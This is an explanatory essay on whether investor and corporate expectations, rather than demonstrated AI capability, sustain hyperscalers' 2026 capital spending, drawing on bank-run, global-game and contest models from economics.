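# Can Investor Expectations, Rather Than Demonstrated Capability, Drive the AI Race?

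## What would it mean for expectations, not capability, to drive the AI race?

The AI race is the competition among companies to build and sell more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Its most visible part is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres, chips and power equipment. Companies pay for these assets months or years before they know what the assets will earn. In that sense expectations drive the race by definition, as they drive the building of any factory or railway. The narrower claim at issue is that companies and investors might keep the race going because of what they believe about one another, even if what AI can do and what customers pay for it would not support the spending.

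### Who decides, and who pays

AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the models. They rent much of their computing from hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. Alphabet and Meta both build data centres and train their own models. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors, so a good part of hyperscalers' capex becomes chip makers' revenue. Some suppliers also invest in their customers, a practice that critics call circular financing.

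The hyperscalers' managers set the capex budgets, but shareholders and analysts can press them about the size. In a conversation that Alphabet posted, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked the company's chief financial officer what analysis of returns lay behind a rise from about $90 billion in one year to about $180 billion in the next. The labs also influence the budgets, because hyperscalers build capacity to fill the labs' orders, which rest on guesses about future needs. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) bases its estimate of Amazon's 2027 capex partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use seven gigawatts of computing built on Amazon's Trainium chips.

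The hyperscalers' shareholders bear the cost first. Free cash flow is the cash a business has left after capex to pay dividends, buy back shares or save. For Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta combined, it fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Alphabet's capex in the third quarter equalled 121% of its operating cash flow (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*), and the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes.

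Lenders have become more important as the big spenders' cash has run down. Oracle, the smallest of the five, raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in its 2026 fiscal year and expects to raise about $40 billion more in the next. Its customers also cover some of the cost through prepayments and hardware they supply themselves, which account for $75 billion of its large AI contracts. Unlike a shareholder, a lender earns only fixed interest however large the returns are, but still loses money if the borrower cannot repay. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found that the build-out had not yet taken on the kind of financing that made the dot-com boom fragile. It identified the main risk as a shift from cash to debt before returns justify the spending.

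### The size of the build-out

Wachter and Wachter added up the capex of five companies from securities filings and managers' forecasts. The total was flat in 2022 and 2023, then rose by about half in 2024 and by more than two thirds in 2025. The last column below adds the guidance the companies have given since. Fitzgerald compiled it in October for the first four companies. Oracle's comes from 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of the company's September earnings call.

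| Capex, $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in June | Latest guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 90–95 (year to May 2027) |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | – |

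The first four companies now plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, compared with $690 billion in the June forecast. Including Oracle would bring the total above $800 billion, although its fiscal year ends five months after the others' and it expects a net cash outlay of no more than $70 billion.

The five-firm total rose from 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 to 0.8% in 2024 and 1.2% in 2025, and the June forecast for 2026 is 2.4%. Investment in telecommunications in the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5%. The comparison with US GDP is rough because the companies report worldwide spending. The totals also include things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and the companies count leases differently. The five-firm total leaves out xAI, the lab Elon Musk founded, and four "neoclouds", smaller companies that own data centres and sell computing. These five omitted companies spent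 about $38 billion in 2025. Each of these corrections is much smaller than the increase.

No company had given a formal figure for its 2027 capital spending by June. Wachter and Wachter used signed contracts, leases and revenue plans to estimate a total of $1.09 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP. Amazon has since told investors to expect "meaningfully more" than in 2026. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a wider count by TrendForce, which also includes four Chinese companies and totals $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027.

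### Three beliefs behind one budget

A manager who says that her company must not fall behind might believe that winning the AI race would be enormously valuable, that rivals are about to outspend the company, or that investors will reward the companies that build most. People often call all three beliefs "hype", but different evidence bears on each, and a person can hold one without the others.

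The first expectation is about how large the payoff from AI could be. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" in October and said that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, could reach a trillion dollars of annual revenue in five to ten years. This is a belief about technology and customers, and it would make sense even for a company with no competitors.

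Expectations about how the winners will divide the market also matter. *Progress and peril* (2026), from the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, says the perception that only a few players with superior technology will end up dominating the market may partly drive the investment race. Jassy, by contrast, expects six to eight frontier models of similar quality to coexist within two or three years, as 鲍 (2026) reported in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. A company that expects many winners has reason to build what its customers will use, whereas one that expects only a few has reason to build more than its rivals, regardless of what its customers need this year.

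The second belief concerns what rivals will spend. Companies publish capex figures every quarter, so they mainly have to guess about later years, and they have some clues about those too. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031, so a competitor is unlikely to expect Alphabet to stop spending soon. It is less clear whether the competitor should respond by spending more, because rivals' capacity could make the race more urgent, or it could flood the market and make another data centre a poor investment.

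The third belief is about what other investors will pay. An investor may think a company's stock costs more than its future profits justify but buy it anyway, expecting to sell to someone more optimistic. A lender may similarly count on another lender to refinance the debt when it falls due. These beliefs affect construction by changing the price of capital. When the share price is higher, a company's owners give up less of the company for each dollar they raise.

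Share prices offer some evidence of these beliefs, but they are hard to interpret. In the last week of October 2026, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, wiping out about $500 billion of market value, while Amazon's dropped roughly 7% and Microsoft's rose about 4% in after-hours trading. All three companies had reported fast growth in cloud computing and very large capital spending. But Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that investors in Alphabet were worried about its search business, which grew 12% where analysts had expected 15%. The price alone doesn't show whether the fall reflected a lower estimate of Alphabet's own profits, doubts about AI spending, or a guess about how other shareholders would react.

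### What AI has earned, and what people expect of it

Demonstrated capability is what existing models can do, and demonstrated revenue is what customers have paid. Anticipated capability is what people expect from future models, or from existing ones that become cheaper to run. Arguments about whether the boom has "real" support tend to go wrong because one side cites demonstrated results while the other doubts anticipated capability.

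There is plenty of evidence that customers want the computing. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that AWS sales rose 39.3% to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest growth in nearly five years. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48%. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Oracle's executives said that customers were using 97.9% of its AI processors, and that contracts expiring that quarter had renewed or resold at prices 20% higher. Most of those contracts were for processors at least four years old, which would not gain in price if nobody wanted the computing.

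Still, demand in 2026 pays for only part of what the companies are building. AWS now earns at a rate of $184 billion a year, by Amazon's (2026) own figures, and holds $578 billion in unfilled signed orders. Two years of growth at the 40% Jassy forecasts would bring AWS to roughly $360 billion a year, and the rest of his trillion dollars a year is expectation about later years. The signed orders fall between current demand and expectation. They bind the customer, but their value depends on the customer's ability to pay, which for a lab that still relies on outside funding depends partly on what investors believe.

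Meta is another example of the split between demonstrated and anticipated results. Meta (2026) reported that its revenue rose 26% in the third quarter while its costs rose 68%, which cut its operating margin from 40% to 20%. Its managers say that its AI agent, Muse, takes a great deal of computing to run, and they expect to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That gain has not been demonstrated, so people can agree on every published number and still disagree about the forecast.

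### Best replies and equilibria

Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can be used to describe when a belief matters. Suppose two colleagues are going to the same dinner, and each must decide beforehand whether to hire a suit for $50. Each would pay $100 to avoid being the only one underdressed. Neither gains anything from being the only one in a suit.

If Anna expects Ben to dress casually, hiring a suit would waste $50, so she should dress casually too. If she expects him to wear a suit, dressing casually would embarrass her as much as losing $100, so she should hire one. Her best reply is the choice that serves her best given what she expects him to do. Ben reasons the same way. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which each person's choice is a best reply to the others', and this dinner has two. In one, both dress casually, and in the other,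 both hire suits. Each is $50 worse off when both hire suits, but neither would do better by switching to casual clothes alone.

In the dinner example, the fundamentals are the price of hire and the colleagues' feelings about clothes. For an AI investment, they are what it would earn given the technology and demand, apart from what others believe about it. When the same fundamentals allow more than one equilibrium, which economists call multiple equilibria, expectations determine which one occurs.

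If each colleague would instead pay $80 to be the only one in a suit, Anna gains $30 by hiring one even when she expects Ben to dress casually, and she still does better by hiring when she expects him in a suit. The same is true for Ben, so both hire. The outcome looks like the wasteful equilibrium of the first dinner, with two people in costly suits and neither ahead, but it doesn't depend on expectations, because Anna would hire a suit even if she were persuaded that Ben would dress casually. An AI race could likewise be wasteful, and every participant could sincerely regret it, without beliefs about rivals sustaining it.

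### A test for the claim

The two dinners suggest testing whether spending changes when a belief changes but capability and revenue do not. If it does, the second question is whether the new spending confirms the belief.

Expectations sustain the race by themselves only when they change spending and that spending makes them come true. At the first dinner, the colleagues wear suits because each expects the others to. If a belief changes spending but events then contradict it, the belief was a mistake. Investors may fund a great deal of construction because of it, but only until the evidence shows they were wrong. If spending stays the same, the belief had no effect, as at the second dinner.

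Different beliefs are confirmed in different ways. A company that raises its budget because it expects rivals to raise theirs is proved right if they do, perhaps in response to its own announcement. Investors who buy because they expect others to pay more are proved right, at least for a time, if their buying lifts the price. Belief in a large prize is harder to analyse, because spending can itself produce better models and new customers. "Fixed" must therefore refer to the starting point: what models can do and earn today, and how much more a given amount of spending would add. If optimism leads to spending on data centres, and the data centres then yield the capability that the optimists predicted, the optimism helped make the prediction come true, but only because the technology was capable of it.

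Nobody can run this test directly, because beliefs changed alongside everything else in 2026 and there is no other version of that year to compare it with. Wachter and Wachter instead take the spending as given and work out how productive companies must expect AI to become. Their calculation assumes that the companies are maximising their value, so it cannot show whether the expectation is sound or a shared error. Changes in budgets can also mislead. Between July and October, Microsoft lowered its planned capex for 2026 by $5 billion. Fitzgerald reports the company's explanation that outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, but the cut might look like fading confidence or a response to falling free cash flow across the industry.

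## How can a belief cause the event it predicts?

Economists have studied self-fulfilling beliefs most closely in banking. In a bank run, many depositors withdraw their money at once because each expects the others to, and their withdrawals can ruin a bank that would otherwise have paid everyone. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) presents the standard model of such a run. In the model, the bank's investments are free of risk, so if the bank fails, the cause is what the depositors expected of one another.

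### A sound bank that can still fail

Diamond (2007) gives a numerical example of the model in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*. A hundred people have $1 each. Their only investment turns $1 into $2 after two periods, but returns just the original $1 if stopped after one. Twenty-five of them will need their money after one period. Nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and nobody can check a person's claim to be one of them, so ordinary insurance against needing cash early would not work.

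A bank gets around this by taking in the $100, investing all of it, and letting each depositor choose between $1.28 after one period and about $1.81 after two. If only the 25 who need cash withdraw early, the bank cashes in $32 of its investment to pay them. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, which gives the other 75 depositors about $1.81 each. The average payout is a little lower than if everyone had invested alone ($1.68 against $1.75), but people who dislike risk accept that because the deposit pays more if they need cash early.

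The weakness is that the bank has promised more than it could raise today. If all 100 depositors asked for $1.28 after one period, it would owe $128 and have $100. A depositor who does not need cash early therefore has to guess how many others will withdraw. If a fraction f of all depositors do, each person who waits receives

2 × (1 − 1.28f) / (1 − f)

| Depositors withdrawing early | Payment for waiting | Payment for withdrawing early |
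|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.81 | $1.28 |
| 40% | $1.63 | $1.28 |
| 56.25% | $1.28 | $1.28 |
| 70% | $0.69 | $1.28 |
| 79% or more | nothing | $1.28 until the money runs out |

A patient depositor is better off withdrawing once she expects more than 56.25% of all depositors to withdraw. The 25 who need cash count towards that figure, so if 32 of the 75 patient depositors are expected to withdraw, the rest will want to withdraw too.

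The game has two equilibria. In one, only the 25 withdraw and everyone gets what the bank promised. In the other, everyone rushes to the bank, which pays 78 people in full and has almost nothing left for the last 22. The depositors get back $1 on average, which each could have had without risk by never using the bank. The run also does damage outside the bank, because the bank has to call in loans, which interrupts the production they were funding.

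Both outcomes start from the same investment and the same needs for cash, so this bank meets the test for a self-fulfilling belief. Most beliefs about withdrawals would fail it. If every depositor expected 40% to withdraw, waiting would still pay $1.63, so the patient depositors would wait, only 25% would withdraw, and the forecast would be wrong. A run starts only if nearly everyone's expectations change by a large amount.

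Diamond therefore argues that a run needs a trigger that depositors see and believe others see too. A newspaper story about the bank's troubles could start a run even if many readers knew it was wrong, because they might expect others to act on it. He adds that a bank has good reason to keep a large lobby, since passers-by who see a queue in the street may conclude that a run has begun.

Shell (2007) points out in *Sunspot Equilibrium* that people who knew a run was coming would not deposit money in such a bank, so there would be no deposits to run on. Runs can occur among rational depositors only if they consider a run possible but unlikely. Shell's work with James Peck found that the best deposit contract allows runs when their probability is small and prevents them when it is large. The same logic applies to any account in which investors knowingly fund something fragile. They can accept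 some chance of collapse, but would not invest if they were certain to be caught in it.

There is disagreement about how many real runs fit the model. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the argument that Americans in 1933 ran on banks they considered sound because they wanted gold before Franklin Roosevelt devalued the dollar. Expectations also drove that run, but they were about government policy, and the depositors would have had a reason to withdraw even if nobody else did.

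### Insurance that never has to pay

Suppose the government guarantees the $1.28 and the $1.81 however many people withdraw. Each of the 75 patient depositors then waits, whatever she thinks the others will do, because $1.81 is more than $1.28. Only the 25 who need cash withdraw, the bank pays everyone from its own investments, and the guarantee costs nothing.

But the promise has to be believable. A government can make a believable promise without holding reserves because it can tax people, including those who withdrew first. A private insurer would have to hold enough money to cover a run. Diamond and Dybvig also distinguish insurance from a central bank that lends to troubled banks at its own discretion. Depositors might doubt that the central bank would choose to lend, and that doubt could start a run.

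A bank could instead announce that it will stop paying after 25 early withdrawals. This "suspension of convertibility" leaves $68 invested no matter how many people queue, so patient depositors have no reason to join them. The policy works well only if the bank knows how many people will need cash. If 35 people need it, 10 of them cannot withdraw it.

Insurance also helps to separate a self-fulfilling panic from a justified one. It would keep depositors calm even at a bank full of bad loans, but the insurer would then have to cover the losses. The insurer pays nothing only if depositors were afraid solely because other depositors were. Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren’t Madness* explains that insurance can also lead a bank to take bigger risks, because the bank knows that risky loans won't frighten its depositors.

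### Beauty contests and sunspots

The bank's depositors care about one another's choices because those choices affect how much money is left. A stock investor who plans to sell soon cares more directly about others' opinions, because those opinions set the price she will get. The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936), compared professional investing to musical chairs, which people play with zest although they all know somebody will end up without a seat.

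Keynes's better-known comparison is with a newspaper competition. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. To win, a reader ignores her own taste and guesses what the others will pick, knowing that they are guessing too. In the passage reprinted in Chicago Booth's *Keynes’s ‘Beauty Contest’*, he describes players "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and suspects that some take this guessing further.

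Almost any six faces could win this contest if everyone expected them to. Shares are different because they also give their owner a claim on the company's profits, but those profits matter less to a buyer the sooner she plans to sell.

Keynes's contest doesn't explain how people settle on one set of faces. Cass and Shell (1983), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, studied what could coordinate them. They separated events that affect the fundamentals, such as rain on a harvest, from events that do not, which they called "sunspots". The name alludes to the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who tried to explain the business cycle by actual sunspots. Suppose all the bank's depositors expect a run whenever an observatory reports a sunspot. The sunspot has no effect on the bank's loans, but after a report each depositor withdraws because they expect the others to, and the resulting run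 proves them right.

Cass and Shell's own model contains only consumers, who trade goods and securities, calculate correctly and agree on how likely a sunspot is. Cass and Shell first showed that if all of these consumers could buy insurance against sunspots in advance, sunspots would have no effect. The total supply of goods is the same with or without a sunspot, so people who dislike risk would trade with each other until their own consumption was the same either way. But people born after the sunspot appears cannot have bought insurance against it. Once the model includes them, there can be equilibria in which a sunspot changes prices and what people consume, alongside one in which it changes nothing. If people disagree about the odds of a sunspot, they bet against one another, and sunspots always have an effect.

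Cass and Shell proved that self-fulfilling waves of optimism are consistent with rational behaviour, but they did not show how to predict them. Anyone who can choose the "sunspot" after the event can explain any boom or crash this way, so the theory offers little help in deciding whether a particular boom rests on expectations.

### Why small private errors leave one outcome

In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proposed a way out of this problem by dropping the assumption that everyone knows the fundamentals exactly. In a "global game", each player sees the fundamentals with a small private error, and this determines which of the self-fulfilling beliefs people will hold. In *Global Games* (2000), Morris and Shin extended the argument from two players to many.

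Suppose many investors are each deciding whether to fund a project. Staying out pays 0. Investing pays θ + ℓ − 1, where θ is the fundamental and ℓ is the share of the others who invest. An investor therefore gets θ if everyone else invests too, and θ − 1 if no one else does.

If everyone knows θ exactly, there are three cases:

- When θ is above 1, investing pays even for someone who does it alone, so everyone invests.
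- When θ is below 0, investing loses money even if everyone joins in, so nobody invests.
- When θ is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria. At θ = 0.3, for example, each investor gains 0.3 if all invest, but a lone investor loses 0.7. Everyone investing and nobody investing are both self-fulfilling.

Even here, investors' shared optimism would not make a project with θ below 0 profitable, though they might fund one by mistake.

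Now suppose investors do not know θ. Each sees a private signal x, which equals θ plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of, say, 0.1, and investors have no other information about θ. An investor's best estimate of θ is then x.

An investor whose signal is below 0 stays out, because she expects to lose money even if everyone else invests. An investor whose signal is exactly 0 expects half of the others to have lower signals, because her own error is as likely to be high as low. She knows those investors will stay out, so she expects at most half of the others to invest, and her expected payoff is at most 0 + ½ − 1 = −½. She stays out too, and so does anyone whose signal is only slightly above 0.

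To find how far this goes, suppose the others invest only if their signals are above some cutoff k. An investor with signal x expects a payoff of

x − Φ((k − x) / (√2 σ))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Here it gives the share of the others she expects to stay out. The √2 comes in because two people's signals differ by both of their errors. With k = 0 and σ = 0.1, the expected payoff is zero at x ≈ 0.15, so nobody with a signal below 0.15 will invest. Everyone can work that out as well, so k rises to 0.15, and the same calculation rules out investing below 0.25, then 0.31, then 0.36, and so on.

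The same argument also works downward from high signals. Anyone with a signal above 1 invests, which makes investing safe enough for people with signals above 0.85, then 0.75, then 0.69. Each sequence of cutoffs stops only where an investor whose signal equals the cutoff expects a payoff of zero. Setting x = k in the formula gives an expected payoff of k − Φ(0) = k − ½, so both stop at ½. In the only equilibrium left, people invest if their signal is above ½ and stay out if it is below.

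A shorter argument gives the same answer. An investor at the cutoff does not know whether her signal is among the highest or the lowest, so she treats every value of ℓ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average is ½, so she expects investing to pay x + ½ − 1, which is positive only if x is above ½. The size of the error does not matter, because however precise her signal is, she still cannot tell from it whether the others' signals are higher or lower than hers. Game theorists call an action "risk-dominant" if it is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to take either action. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Global Games* gives the risk-dominant action as the general solution for games with two players and two actions.

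Expectations still matter a lot in this game. When θ is 0.4, everyone would gain if all invested, but with σ = 0.1 only 16% do, because most fear that the others won't. When θ is 0.6, 84% invest. With σ = 0.01, the same rise from 16% to 84% happens between θ = 0.49 and θ = 0.51. Unlike in the sunspot theory, the fundamentals determine the expectations. A funding collapse after a small piece of bad news could therefore come from a small change in θ near the cutoff, without an independent shift in mood.

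A single cutoff also makes it possible to predict what would move it. Morris and Shin apply the method to lenders who can either renew a loan or take their collateral and leave. The project fails if too many leave. More collateral protects a lender if the project fails, but it also makes leaving more attractive, so the project fails in more cases. When there is little collateral to begin with, adding some can lower the overall value of the debt. A theory that lets beliefs jump for any reason could not produce this result.

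### Public news and market prices

Those results assume that all the information is private. In practice investors also read the same news. Morris and Shin add a public signal y, which everyone sees and knows that everyone else sees. It equals θ on average, with a standard error of τ. There is then sure to be a single equilibrium only if

(σ² / τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π

In words, private information must be precise enough compared with the public signal. If τ is 0.1, σ has to be below about 0.035.

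Suppose instead that both errors are 0.1 and the public signal is 0.5. Investors now combine the two signals into an estimate of θ, and three cutoffs for that estimate are possible: close to 0, at 0.5 and close to 1. Nearly everyone invests if the cutoff is close to 0, and hardly anyone does if it is close to 1.

The earlier argument fails because an investor at the cutoff no longer thinks her estimate is in the middle of everyone's estimates. If her estimate is 0 but the public signal is 0.5, she concludes that most others are more optimistic than she is. She can invest if she expects people that optimistic to invest, but should stay out if she expects them to require an estimate close to 1. Because the public signal makes others' estimates easy to guess, investors can coordinate on either outcome. The same effect explains why markets may react strongly to announcements that contain little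 news.

Share prices are public, and investors watch them closely. Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices* (2006), asked what happens if people trade an asset before playing a coordination game like this one. Their players decide whether to attack a regime, such as a fixed exchange rate, which falls if enough of them attack. Each player trades on private information about the regime's strength, so the asset's price reflects their combined information. Random changes in the asset's supply keep the price from fully revealing the regime's strength.

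When traders have better private information, they trade on it more aggressively, and the price becomes more informative. In the simplest version of the model, halving the error in the private signals cuts the error in the price to a quarter. The price is a public signal, so public information improves faster than private information. Once the errors are small enough, there are several equilibria again, and both outcomes are possible. This reverses the earlier result that, with private signals alone, even tiny errors leave only one outcome.

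An asset's price can become self-fulfilling if the asset's return depends on how many players attack, as the return on a company's shares might depend on whether investors keep funding it. A high price discourages attacks, fewer attacks raise the return, and the higher return justifies the price. Demand for the asset can rise with its price, and the market may have three possible prices for the same fundamentals.

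Angeletos and Werning also get similar results without a price, when people see a noisy public measure of how many others are attacking. Hyperscalers' quarterly capex figures are a broadly similar measure, although they cover the previous quarter's decisions and the measure in the model covers current ones.

These results depend on how the market gathers information. If the asset's return includes some risk unrelated to the game, the price can never become perfectly informative. In the simplest version of the model, only one outcome is then possible when private information is sufficiently precise, but several remain possible when it is only moderately precise. In the version where the players' choices affect the return, several outcomes remain possible even as private information approaches perfect precision. Nobody has estimates of the errors in private and public information about AI's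 future that would show which case applies to AI investment.

Angeletos and Werning's last result is that, even when there is only one equilibrium, better information can make the outcome more sensitive to random noise in the price, because everyone uses that price to predict what everyone else will do. An accidental rise in a share price could then change what people do without a sunspot or a jump between equilibria.

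### Depositors, shareholders and rivals

Bank runs and investment races differ in ways that limit how far these models apply. A run ends when the bank has no money left to pay out, whereas a race continues only while investors keep putting money in. Depositors find out within days whether they were right to panic, but people who fund a data centre may wait years to find out whether they were right to invest. In that time they will learn things about the technology that don't depend on one another's expectations.

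Shareholders also differ from depositors. Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* attributes depositors' urge to be first in line to the bank's promise to redeem deposits at face value on demand. Alphabet makes no such promise, so a shareholder who loses faith can only sell to another investor. If many try to sell, the share price falls, but the company keeps its cash and its data centres. The lower price would limit its spending only indirectly, for example by making it more expensive to sell new shares.

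Lenders are more like depositors. Diamond and Dybvig noted that a run can happen to any firm that uses loans it must keep renewing to pay for assets it cannot quickly sell. A lender who expects the others to refuse renewal may refuse too, even if the firm could repay everyone given time. The danger depends on when the debt falls due. Oracle has borrowed heavily, for example, but lenders who bought its long-term bonds cannot demand early repayment just because they have become nervous. The risk of a run on AI financing therefore comes from short-term borrowing and from labs that need new money every year.

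The assumption that is hardest to apply to AI is that investing becomes more attractive when others invest, which economists call strategic complementarity. It is built into the bank's promises and into the payoff θ + ℓ − 1, and without it neither model would have two equilibria. It may not hold in AI, where rivals' data centres also compete for the same customers. The models also suit crowds of small investors, none of whom can change the outcome alone. But a handful of companies do most of the spending on AI data centres, and each can see that its own budget may change what the others do.

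## Does an AI company spend more because it expects its rivals to?

In a simple model, only two companies build AI, and each can either race or hold back. If both hold back, each earns, say, $10 billion. If both race, they pay for far more data centres, neither gains an advantage, and each earns $4 billion. A company that holds back while its rival races earns $1 billion. Whether expectations matter depends on how much a company earns if it races while its rival holds back.

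| Company's choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 1 |
| Race | 12 (prisoner's dilemma) or 8 (assurance game) | 4 |

If racing alone earns a company 12, each company should race whatever it expects its rival to do. Racing earns it 12 instead of 10 if the rival holds back, and 4 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and earn 4 each, although they could have earned 10 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, as in the dinner example where Anna hires a suit whatever Ben wears. Even if each company became convinced that the other was about to stop, both would keep racing.

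If racing alone yields 8, a company should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, since 10 is more than 8, and race if it expects its rival to race, since 4 is more than 1. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back yields an average of 10p + (1 − p), or 1 + 9p, and racing yields 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 4p. The two are equal when p is 0.6, so the company holds back only if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to do the same. Economists call this an assurance game. Two companies can be stuck racing in it solely because each doubts that the other will hold back.

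### Risk dominance

Mutual restraint is better for both companies in the assurance game, but holding back is riskier than racing. A company with no idea what its rival will do might treat restraint and racing as equally likely. Its expected payoff would then be 5.5 from holding back and 6 from racing, which makes racing the risk-dominant action.

Risk dominance depends on how much a company misses out on when it guesses wrong about its rival. It misses out on 2 if it races while its rival holds back, and 3 if it holds back while its rival races. The 60% threshold is 3 / (3 + 2). If the payoff from racing alone were 7, the threshold would fall to 50%. If it were 6, the threshold would be 43% and restraint would be risk-dominant.

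In a global game, where each company sees the payoffs with a small private error, both would therefore race, even though restraint would also be an equilibrium if they knew the payoffs exactly. Two ways to change that are to reassure each company about the other and to reduce what a company loses by holding back while its rival races. If a company that held back alone earned 3 instead of 1, it would need to be only one-third confident that its rival would also hold back.

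### Falling behind and getting ahead

Many accounts describe the AI boom as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) calls it a strategic trap in which heavy investment is the dominant choice for any large firm. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) describes hyperscalers' capital spending as partly defensive, because a company that does not invest may lose business customers' workloads and partnerships with AI labs.

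The defensive argument gives a plausible reason for a company to race if its rivals do. That reason applies in both games, which differ only in what a company would do if it were confident that its rivals would hold back. The argument therefore cannot establish which game the companies are in.

When both companies race, neither gains ground, so the fall in payoff from 10 to 4 means that racing costs 6. A company that falls behind loses 9. One that gets ahead gains 8 in the prisoner's dilemma and 4 in the assurance game, before subtracting the cost of racing. Expectations therefore decide the outcome only if a company would lose more than 6 by falling behind and gain less than 6 by getting ahead.

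If the companies were competing for a fixed sum, each would gain whatever the other lost. Getting ahead would then earn 9, and racing would be the best choice whatever a company expected its rival to do. An assurance game requires some of the laggard's loss to go to somebody other than the leader. Customers might receive it through lower prices. Investors might also punish a laggard more than they reward a leader, for example by charging the laggard more for capital. In that case, investors' expectations could make an otherwise prudent pause costly.

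The same disagreement appears in arguments about countries. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes the prisoner's dilemma reading, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that an arms-control agreement on AI would be very unstable because "breakout" is too easy. In effect, he claimed that racing against a restrained rival has a payoff of 12.

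In both games, the companies also choose only once. Real companies set budgets every year, and one may hold back even when racing alone would earn it 12 if it expects its rival to retaliate. Racing would then earn it 12 this year and 4 in each later year, instead of 10 every year. Holding back is better for any company that values each year's profit more than a quarter as much as the previous year's. But the threat of retaliation would not deter a company that expected to win the market permanently by racing once, because its rival would have no later chance to retaliate.

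### A contest for one prize

Companies also choose how much to spend, which a game with two options leaves out. Economists usually study that choice with a model called a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. In a contest, every player pays for their effort, but only one or a few win the prize.

Suppose a company spends x while its rivals spend X in total. It wins a prize worth V with probability x / (x + X), as if each dollar bought one raffle ticket. Its expected profit is

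V × x / (x + X) − x

One more dollar raises its expected winnings by V × X / (x + X)². The company should keep spending until that falls to one dollar, which happens when (x + X)² = VX. Its best reply is therefore

x = √(VX) − X

or nothing at all if its rivals spend V or more. For a prize of $100 billion, the formula gives these budgets:

| Rivals' expected total, $ billion | Company's best reply, $ billion |
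|---|---|
| 5 | 17.4 |
| 25 | 25.0 |
| 40 | 23.2 |
| 56.25 | 18.75 |
| 75 | 11.6 |
| 100 or more | 0 |

A company whose rivals spend very little is nearly sure to win with a small budget and has little reason to add to it. As rivals spend more, the company does better to spend more too, but only until their total spending reaches a quarter of the prize's value. Beyond that point, each dollar adds so little to its chance of winning that it does better to cut back. Spending is therefore a strategic complement below that point and a strategic substitute above it.

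The contest has only one equilibrium. Total spending, x + X, is the same number for every company, so the condition (x + X)² = VX means that every company faces the same X and therefore spends the same amount. With n companies, X is (n − 1)x, which gives

x = V(n − 1) / n²

for each company and V(n − 1) / n in total. Four companies competing for $100 billion would spend $18.75 billion each, or $75 billion together. Each has a one-in-four chance of the prize, so its expected profit is $25 billion minus $18.75 billion, or $6.25 billion.

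No other expectation about rivals' spending can come true in this model. If each company expected the other three to spend $25 billion apiece, it would spend only $11.6 billion. If each expected the others to spend $10 billion apiece, it would spend $24.8 billion.

The companies can still waste a great deal of money. If the $100 billion would exist anyway, the $75 billion they spend only determines who gets it. If all four halved their budgets, their odds would stay the same and each company's expected profit would rise to $15.6 billion. But a company that expected its three rivals to halve their budgets would want to spend $24.9 billion itself, so the companies would not keep an agreement to cut spending this way.

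Beliefs about the size of the prize have a much simpler effect, since doubling V doubles every budget. If all four companies thought the prize was worth $200 billion when it was really worth $100 billion, they would spend $150 billion and lose $50 billion between them. Exaggerated hopes about AI could produce severe overbuilding even if no company misjudged its rivals. The spending would not make those hopes come true in this model because it does not change V, though in reality some of it would go towards improving the technology.

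In the contest, a company responds to a rival's bigger budget by raising its own only if it accounts for more than half of all spending. Amazon, the biggest spender, accounts for only about 30% of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. If their capex were purely contest spending, each of the four would respond to news of a rival's expansion by cutting back. Their capex is not purely contest spending, since many of the new data centres serve customers who are already waiting, but the result undermines the assumption that companies racing for a prize must spend more when their rivals do.

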